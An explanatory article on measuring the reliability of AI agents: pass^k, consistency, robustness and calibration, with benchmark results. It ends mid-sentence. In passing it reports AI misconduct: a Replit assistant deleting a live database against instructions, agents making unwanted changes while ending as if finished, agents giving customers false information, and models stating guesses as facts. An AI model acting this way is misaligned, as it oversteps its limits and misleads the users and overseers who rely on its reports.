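# Deploying AI Systems That Are Not Fully Understood: The Reliability Gap and How It Is Measured

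## What it means to deploy a system that is not fully understood

AI systems now answer customers' questions, write and run software, and change records in company databases. The organisations that deploy them cannot fully specify, explain or predict what they will do, and a system that completes a task on one attempt may fail at the same task on the next. The reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do and what people can rely on it to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gathered the views of more than 80,000 people around the world, they raised unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. This concern included invented facts, errors and the work of checking for both.

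### From written rules to trained behaviour

A conventional program follows its source code. If an airline's booking software charges the wrong fare, a programmer can look for the rule that computes fares and correct it. A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights by rewarding some outputs over others. Developers choose the data, the rewards and the design of the network, but they do not write the model's behaviour themselves, so when it makes a mistake there is no such rule for a programmer to read and correct.

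OpenAI deployed models with a habit it had unknowingly encouraged in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, they began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and they did so more with each generation. OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* that one cause was training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and that the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of them but only 2.5% of all responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. Because no one at OpenAI had written an instruction about goblins, the company could not fix the problem by deleting one.

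The output also depends partly on chance. At each step the network computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An unlucky draw early in a long task can change everything after it. On many models developers can set the randomness to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. Rabanser and colleagues point out that identical requests can still give different results, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can change with the load on the server.

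Also, no one has a complete description of what the output should be. A model that handles customer complaints will receive requests its developers did not anticipate, and they can convey what they want only through examples, rewards and general instructions.

Ordinary software is better understood than AI systems, but it is not fully understood either. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues observed that most of the faults left in large programs are "elusive", meaning that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. Specifications of ordinary software also have gaps and mistakes. But when ordinary software fails, programmers can inspect its source code.

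A language model by itself only produces output. Developers make it act by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which takes actions over many steps, such as running code or changing a database. A test of an agent is therefore a test of both together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), and the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold.

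The usual way to compare agents is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of problems that users reported in popular Python projects. An agent's repair succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none that passed before. Each attempt at a task is called a run. Anthropic distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

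### Three senses of "not understood"

People who say that nobody understands these systems may mean any of three things:

- **No full specification.** Nobody can state in advance, for every situation, what counts as correct behaviour.
- **No account of the inner mechanism.** Nobody can say how the weights turn a particular input into a particular output.
- **No dependable prediction.** Nobody can tell beforehand what the system will do, or how often it will fail.

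Simple cases show that the three deficiencies are distinct, but they are easy to treat as one because large language models tend to have all three at once.

Suppose an engineer trains a small neural network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 999. The rules of arithmetic specify the correct answer for every input. There are exactly one million possible pairs, so the engineer can turn off random sampling, run every pair on fixed hardware, and list every answer the network will give, including its mistakes. The engineer can then predict every output, and may lack only an account of the mechanism, such as how the weights carry a digit from one column to the next.

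A forum might use a filter that blocks any post containing one of forty listed words. Anyone can read how it works and predict what it will do with a given post. But nobody has a specification of abuse, so moderators will keep arguing about whether the filter was right to block a user who quoted an insult to complain about it.

A program that simulates a die is short, easy to read and exactly specified, but a player cannot predict its next throw. The player can predict that about 1,000 of 6,000 throws will be sixes. Some uses require predicting single results, while others require only long-run rates. A firm that can tolerate a known share of mistakes in sorting its mail may need only the rate, while a clerk about to approve one large bank transfer wants to know whether the system is right about that transfer.

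The remedies differ as well. When the specification is missing, someone has to decide what the organisation wants. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how an agent should handle unusual cases, and that writing tests forces them to settle the disagreement. When the mechanism is unknown, interpretability researchers try to recover it from the weights. Prediction can improve without knowledge of the mechanism, through repeated observation of what the system does. OpenAI's discovery about the goblins doesn't fit exactly into any of these categories. It explains why a habit arose during training but doesn't describe the computation that produces it.

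### Reliability as engineers define it

Long before language models, engineers had to decide how far to depend on machines that sometimes fail. IEC's *reliability* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines reliability as an item's ability to perform a required function under given conditions for a given length of time. A more general entry, IEC's *reliability* (2015), adds "without failure" and requires engineers to state the unit of the interval, which may be hours, operating cycles or distance travelled. The conditions include the surroundings, the stress on the item, its mode of operation and the maintenance it receives.

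Reliability in this sense can also be a number. The IEC defines the measure *reliability* as the probability R(t₁, t₂) that an item performs as required from time t₁ to time t₂. If the interval starts at zero, engineers write R(t). In the simplest textbook case, an item fails at a constant rate λ and R(t) = e^(−λt). A pump that fails on average once in 10,000 hours then has a reliability of about 0.90 over 1,000 hours and 0.37 over 10,000. An item's reliability depends on the interval, so a figure without one is incomplete. Reliability can also be measured over tasks instead of hours. An assistant that gets each booking right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, has a reliability of 0.9 over one booking and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, over ten.

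Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability as one of five attributes of dependability, which they define as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". Because every real system sometimes fails, they add the practical criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. Reliability is continuity of correct service, while availability is readiness to provide it, so a chatbot that is always online but often wrong has high availability and low reliability. The other three attributes are safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences; integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system; and maintainability, the ability to undergo repair and modification.

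The taxonomy also distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a mistaken line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs only when the error affects the service the user receives. With a trained model, people usually see the failure and have to guess at the error and the fault. The fault may lie in a reward, in the training data or in a pattern spread across the weights, and it can't be traced to a particular line of code.

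### Where the definition strains

To quantify reliability in the classical way, an engineer needs to know what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face, and under what operating conditions the guarantee holds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for agents built on language models.

A system's failure rate is an average over the requests it receives, so it depends on the mix of requests. For example, a support agent might succeed on 99% of password resets and 70% of disputed charges. If nine in ten requests are password resets, it succeeds about 96% of the time. If the two kinds arrive in equal numbers, the same agent succeeds less than 85% of the time. The owner of a narrow support desk can count each kind of request and calculate the average. Nobody can do this for an agent with access to the open web, because it may encounter any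 page, tool or instruction, and nobody has a list of them.

Disagreement about what counts as a failure predates modern AI. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, not just its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Such disputes are common with agents. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it. The benchmark scored the run as a failure, but Anthropic considers the result better for the customer. An airline that had written the policy to prevent such bookings might also consider the run a failure.

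The opposite also happens when an agent makes the right change to a customer's booking but skips the identity check. Scoring rules also contain mistakes. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, and Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks from their own measurements.

Reliability is also defined over a stated length of time. After a thousand hours, a pump is still the one the engineer tested, apart from some wear, but the model behind an AI product may change several times within a year. So may its scaffold, the databases it queries and the format of the results they return. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification of a system in use as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. On that view, installing a new model resumes development, and evidence about the old version applies only partly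 to the new one. For example, a customer who had tested OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 would have had no reason to expect later models to mention goblins. Developers respond with regression tests, which Anthropic describes as tasks that the agent should pass nearly every time and that the team repeats after each change. These tests detect a decline only on the tasks they include.

The engineering definition can still be useful. A company that keeps to one version of the system, accepts only one kind of form and agrees on an answer key meets most of the definition's requirements. For broader uses, Rabanser and colleagues propose to measure what they can now and formalise later, and they note that software reliability engineering began with counts of defects. That order seems sensible, but a reliability figure for an agent then applies only to the tasks, conditions and version tested. In this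 looser sense, reliability is how dependably a system does what people require of it, under stated conditions, across repeated use.

### Capability, reliability and trustworthiness

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average score on a benchmark. In August 2024, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called capability and reliability "somewhat orthogonal" in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, a post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but not reliable at it, and they thought the techniques that bring a system to 90% were unlikely to also bring it to 100%. Their example was a travel agent that books holidays to the right destination nine times in ten. Nobody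 would keep using it, because people expect a product to behave like software. By October of that year, the description of an interview with Narayanan, The TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Agents* (2024), used the phrase "capability and reliability gap". Kapoor's *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter* (2025) distinguished the two more sharply, defining capability as success at least once in many attempts and reliability as success every time.

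The travel agent is capable but unreliable. A refund program that handles only unused tickets bought directly from the airline, and passes every other request to staff, is the reverse. It can do very little, but it is almost always right on the requests it handles, and the staff know which requests those are. Many businesses would prefer it to a brilliant assistant that attempts everything, at least for work that nobody checks afterwards.

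Neither property is enough to make a system trustworthy, meaning that evidence justifies relying on it for a given use. A program that screens loan applications can consistently apply an unfair rule. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and adds several others, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. An untested system may also be reliable, but its owner would have no good grounds for depending on it.

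Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, which needs no justification and may be unthinking or even unwilling. They measure it by how little one has prepared for the other party's failures. By that measure, a company that lets an agent alter its only copy of a database trusts the agent completely, even if its managers say they are being careful.

The meaning of "reliability" has shifted somewhat since the 2024 post and Kapoor's talk, which called a system unreliable if it failed too often. In *New Paper*, a later post about the Princeton research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as how often a system fails and reliability as how it fails. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One succeeds on the same 60% every time, so its owner can learn which jobs to withhold from it. The other has a 60% chance of success on every job, so its owner can't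 learn which ones to withhold. The engineering definition of reliability, the probability of operating without failure, is closer to the earlier usage. Both meanings are worth keeping, because people who deploy a system need to know how often it will fail and whether its failures follow a pattern they can plan around.

Four properties describe that pattern. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs under identical conditions give the same result. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the wording of a request, the tools or the surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Predictability is whether people can foresee failures, in particular whether the system's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Severity of failure is the harm done when something goes wrong, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database that it had been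 instructed to leave alone. Rabanser and colleagues, who call this last property "safety", drew all four from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them in 15 models.

Not every use requires a high score on every measure of reliability. A perfectly consistent brainstorming tool, for example, would be little help because it would offer the same ideas every time.

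## Consistency and robustness: whether success repeats

Suppose an airline's AI support agent receives the same refund request five times, with the same customer record and policy, and approves it three times. The airline would be treating customers in identical situations differently, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a risk to its reputation and possibly a legal liability. A single run would not reveal this problem, so testers run each task many times, under identical conditions to measure consistency and under slightly changed conditions to measure robustness.

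### Three ways to count successes

Pass@1 is the average success rate of single runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers use pass@k mainly for programming tasks, where automatic tests can identify a working program among many attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the agent to succeed on the first attempt.

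To estimate these numbers, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, but it is too high on average, because a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. Yao and colleagues give estimates without this bias:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas give the probability that k runs picked at random from the n recorded runs are all successes (pass^k) or include at least one success (pass@k). If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k is 3, there are 120 possible selections. Of these, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29, and pass@3 is 119/120, or about 0.99. Simply cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 would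 give a pass^3 of about 0.34.

The tester calculates this for each task, then averages the results. Two agents with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different values of pass^k. Suppose the two 60% agents from the previous section each attempt ten tasks. Agent A has a 0.6 chance of solving each one, while agent B always solves six and never solves the other four.

| | pass@1 | pass^8 | pass@8 | Outcome consistency |
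|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 0.6 chance on every task | 0.6 | 0.017 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| Agent B: always solves six, never four | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Agent C: fails every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A's chance of eight successes in a row is 0.6⁸, or about 0.017, on every task. Agent B's is 1 on six tasks and 0 on four, which averages 0.6. A company that sends results straight to customers should prefer B, once it knows which six tasks B can do. But if the company can easily check results and discard bad ones, it should prefer A, which almost always solves a task within eight attempts. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that an agent never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share that it can solve at all.

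The last column shows what Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)². The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score. The score is therefore 0 at that success rate and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so agent C scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate consistency from capability. But the score is meaningless without the success rate, and a developer could raise it by making an agent fail more consistently.

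Small samples also inflate the score. With K runs per task, the expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because any uneven split between successes and failures raises the score, and five runs always split unevenly.

Two runs can also succeed in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare the kinds of action an agent takes in each run, their order, and the resources it uses. A programming agent may edit the login form first on one run and write the tests first on another, which makes its work harder to audit even if both versions are correct. Large differences in resource use make an agent hard to budget for, however often it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47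 tool calls on an identical request.

### Why identical requests get different results

Developers control the randomness of a model's choices with a setting called temperature. Results can vary even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects how it rounds them.

On a machine that keeps only three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations for every token, and although it keeps more digits, the order of addition can still change the result.

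The order changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, and the software may divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Rabanser and colleagues also list as a cause the scheduling of parallel calculations on the chip, which varies from run to run.

A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher and so change the rest of the text.

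With an agent, such differences can spread beyond the text. One changed word in a search may return a different document, which may lead the agent to change a different record, which it then reads at a later step. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how fast two runs diverge. Rabanser and colleagues say that errors compound over long interactions and cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative and emotional in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. That case shows a decline within one conversation, which is somewhat different from two runs of the same task diverging.

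In practice, many agents do not run at temperature zero. Providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Other models may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their tests at temperature zero may overstate how reliable such agents can be.

In most tests of customer service agents, another language model plays the customer and phrases the same request differently each time. Pass^k then measures whether the agent can handle a range of conversations about one problem. This is closer to real use than repeating a fixed script, but it makes it harder to tell whether an inconsistency came from the agent or the simulated customer.

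### The original τ-bench result

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 to test agents on conversations with customers. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a company's database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

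The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Because an ambiguous instruction could make a good agent look inconsistent, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with few or no successes. (Other researchers still found errors in the airline tasks later.)

OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs in the retail tasks and 35% in the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. If, like agent A, it had been equally likely to succeed on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

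### Twenty runs on each of 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks set at five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and personnel desk. The tasks include changing a group booking, adding a driver to a policy and giving an employee access to a program. Customers often leave out facts that the agent has to ask for or look up.

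A fixed model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer in every run. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the company's data. Afterwards a program compares the final database with the correct one and rejects wrong values, missing changes and extra changes. The agent may take any steps that lead to the correct result. Li and colleagues tested 18 models 20 times on each task, or 10,140 runs per model. Five of them show the range of results:

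| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks failed all 20 times | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% | 54 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra closely resembles agent B, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, closely resembles agent A. Their average success rates differ by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra got the same result on every attempt for about three-quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on about four-fifths. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved only 68 every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1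 and second on pass^20, where it was statistically tied with Claude Opus 5.

For unattended work, GPT-6 Astra is clearly a better choice than Kimi-K3, although their pass@1 scores don't distinguish them. This assumes that the company deploying it first tests it on the company's own tasks and doesn't use it for those it always fails.

The pass^20 figures are slightly too high. Li and colleagues used the simple estimate, (c/20)^20, because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with a failure and so can't distinguish between weak models. Under their formula, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still adds 0.36 to the total. Kimi-K3's reported figure is 17.6%, but it passed only 13.4% of the tasks in all 20 runs. The figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the share of tasks it passed every time, so they probably calculated it differently. Claude Opus 5 is still narrowly ahead of GPT-6 Astra when only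 tasks passed every time are counted, with 241 to 231.

Some of the measured inconsistency does not come from the agents. Li and colleagues counted crashed connections and other system errors as failures. The simulated customer also made mistakes. In a sample of 19,390 of its messages, two AI judges flagged 6.3% for contradicting the facts of the case or adding important details to them, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. Some failures may also have been counted as successes, because on 477 of the tasks an agent passed if it changed the database correctly, even if it then told the customer something false.

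### Five runs on professional and programming tasks

People who use benchmark scores often have only one recorded run per task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined whether such results would repeat. They ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments in fields such as medicine and finance, five times with each of five models. The benchmark sorts scores into pass, partial and fail. They called a task unstable for a model if the five runs did not all fall in the same category, and they excluded runs that failed because of infrastructure problems.

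The share of unstable tasks ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one task about genetic variants, GPT-5.6 Sol had a recorded score of 1.0, the maximum, but its five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recorded score of 1.0 on a task about pricing stock options and scored 1.0 on all five repeats.

In a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Its scores were nearly identical across runs on most tasks but varied widely on a minority. For every model, the average over all tasks hardly changed between runs because lucky passes and unlucky failures cancelled out. A benchmark average can therefore be accurate even when many of the individual results are not repeatable.

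Even average scores vary somewhat between runs. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that pass@1 varied by up to 6 percentage points depending on which run they selected. That variation is larger than some of the improvements developers announce.

Sediqin and colleagues repeated the exercise with public results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of 180 recorded passes by five models, 68 changed to a failure in at least one of five runs. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes, 21 were unstable. Claude Opus 5.5 was less variable than the older Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more variable on Agents' Last Exam, though the samples are too small to be sure of either difference.

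Five runs per task is a small sample for measuring consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 25% of the 87 tasks, but when Sediqin and colleagues reran 50 of those tasks with the same settings, it was unstable on 23 of them (46%), compared with the 13 or so expected from the earlier result. Short tests can also miss instability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row and looking perfectly stable.

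### Changing what should not matter

Real customers do not repeat the benchmark's wording, and real databases change. To measure robustness, a tester runs the same tasks under normal and changed conditions and compares the success rates. Rabanser and colleagues define it as

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and 72% under the changed conditions has a robustness of 0.9. Robustness is capped at 1, so an agent that happens to do better under the changed conditions scores no higher than one that does equally well in both.

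Like outcome consistency, the ratio is not very informative by itself. An agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks before and after the change is perfectly robust by this definition. The ratio can also be 1 when the change makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail. Because an agent's results vary between runs even when the task stays the same, a failure on a reworded task may have nothing to do with the wording. Testers need repeated runs with both wordings to find out whether the wording caused the failure.

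Rabanser and colleagues make three kinds of change:

- **Wording.** They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", for instance, should lead to the same action.
- **Data and tools.** They changed the names and formats that the agent's tools use. A flight database might list the price before the departure time instead of after it, or write a date as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15".
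- **Faults.** They made tools fail with a probability of 20%. A robust agent tries again or uses another source. A fragile one may give up, treat the error message as proof that nothing exists, or invent the missing information.

In their tests, most models coped better with faults and changed formats than with paraphrases.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined such changes in a single test. It uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For agents, Gupta treats two instructions as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state. Two agents may take different steps to book a meeting, as long as the right meeting ends up in the calendar.

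Gupta's light changes were synonyms, different date formats and reordered requirements. The medium level added paraphrases, irrelevant information and customers who correct themselves halfway through. These last two go beyond rewording and might make the task harder for a person too. For faults, Gupta borrowed from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working. The faults included timeouts, rate-limit errors, incomplete answers and outdated data.

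Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs in each condition. Each model ran in two scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools. Reflexion also has the model review its failures and try to learn from them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with medium changes to the wording, a robustness of 0.91. GPT-4o succeeded 88.8% of the time with medium changes but cost 82 times as much. When Gupta combined changed wording with tool faults, Gemini's success rate fell to 84%.

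ReAct, the simpler scaffold, recovered from 38 of 47 errors under faults, while Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that reviewing mistakes, as Reflexion does, may make faults worse, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The evidence for a difference between fault types is even weaker. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when the only faults were refusals for too many requests, a difference of four runs out of 80.

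Gupta concludes that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20 to 40%, and advises companies to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to succeed 70 to 80% of the time in use. The measured losses were smaller, at about 9 percentage points from changed wording and 13 from changed wording and faults together. The advice may be right for harder tasks, but this experiment does not establish that.

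Li and colleagues' findings on how newer agents handle errors are less reassuring. They sorted the failed runs in Thinkingbox by cause and found that in about 80% of them, on average across models, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, a refused action or an unsuccessful search. This category's share is raised by their sorting rule, which gives it priority when a run has several problems. But these errors are also harder to recover from than a timeout, because trying again does not help. In one run, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The bank's policy required the agent to handle this as a new access request. The agent instead tried to grant the permission directly, received an error message that the employee already had access, and never recovered. An agent can pass a test that injects timeouts by retrying, even if it cannot work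 out why a system refused its request.

### When variation is useful

Consistency is not always desirable, even outside brainstorming. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that tries different routes may find a better one or get around an unexpected obstacle, but they argue that users can weight each measure to suit their purpose, or leave it out.

Much of the conflict between consistency and variety disappears once the tester decides what has to repeat. A novelist may want a different plot every time but expect the detective to survive in all of them. If any plot that follows the instructions counts as a success, pass^k penalises only plots that break them. Measures that compare an agent's steps or costs from run to run also penalise variety, so they make sense mainly where someone has to audit the work or pay for it.

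Developers also need variation to train models. Li and colleagues used a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same task several times and training strengthens whatever the better attempts had in common. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so Li and colleagues left out tasks that a model nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Training on the rest raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox from 51.7% to 60.8%.

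In exploratory work, one success may be enough. A programmer who can test each attempt automatically needs only one that works, so pass@k is the right measure. With 20 attempts and a perfect checker, Kimi-K3 would solve 94% of the Thinkingbox tasks and Claude Opus 5 would solve 79%, although Claude Opus 5 scores higher on pass^20.

That advantage depends on failed attempts doing no harm and on someone being able to recognise the successful one. Thinkingbox restores the database before each run, but a real company's records stay changed. In 43% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent had made unwanted changes. The failures were also hard to spot from the conversation, because in 81% of them the agent had changed some record and ended normally, as if it had finished the job. A company that relies on repeated attempts needs a test copy of its systems and an independent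 check of the result, and for many business tasks it has neither.

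## Predictability: whether failures can be foreseen

Checking every result can take as much time as doing the work by hand, so a company would rather check only the results that are likely to be wrong. The system may help by reporting low confidence when it is likely to fail, or the people who use it may learn which tasks it gets wrong. Either can happen without the other. For example, an experienced clerk might know that a model always mishandles group bookings, even though the model reports high confidence on them.

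### Measuring a system's confidence

For each run, a tester needs to know how confident the system is that it succeeded and whether it did. Rabanser and colleagues got the confidence figures by asking each agent to rate itself after it finished a task. They then used three measures.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. The tester sorts the runs into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

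ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0.

Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To calculate it, the tester pairs every successful run with every failed run and finds the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means every success had higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

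The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better.

Suppose three agents each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. Agent D always reports 70% confidence. Agent E reports 90% on half the tasks, where it succeeds 45 times out of 50, and 50% on the other half, where it succeeds 25 times out of 50. Agent F has the same results as E but reports 99% on the first half and 98% on the second.

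| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D: always 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Agent E: 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Agent F: 99% or 98% | 0.285 | 0.74 | 0.289 |

Agent D is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. But its user learns nothing about which answers to check. If the user checks 50 of them at random, they will find 15 of the 30 failures on average. Checking the 50 tasks on which agent E reported 50% would find 25. The same method works with agent F, as long as the user has noticed that 98% is a bad sign. (The AUROC formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so agent D would score 0 under it.)

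An agent gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is p and the agent reports c, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when c equals p. But the first term depends only on the success rate. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% has a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than agent D's, even though its reports are just as useless for distinguishing failures from successes. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so that measure can rise just because models have become more accurate. Measuring calibration and discrimination separately is more informative. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

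Mistakes in a benchmark also distort these figures. An agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, predictability improved more than any other part of reliability, mainly because calibration improved.

A self-rating at the end of a task also comes too late to prevent harm. If an agent has already paid a refund, a low rating can help staff decide which payments to review, but it can't stop the payment. An agent that rates its work accurately afterwards might not have been able to predict a failure before it acted.

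### Why models guess

Language models often state invented facts with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation of hallucination with pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. They show that, under certain assumptions, a model that has only been pretrained will hallucinate about such facts at least as often as the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even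 if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests may be training them to present guesses as facts.

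Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect to score

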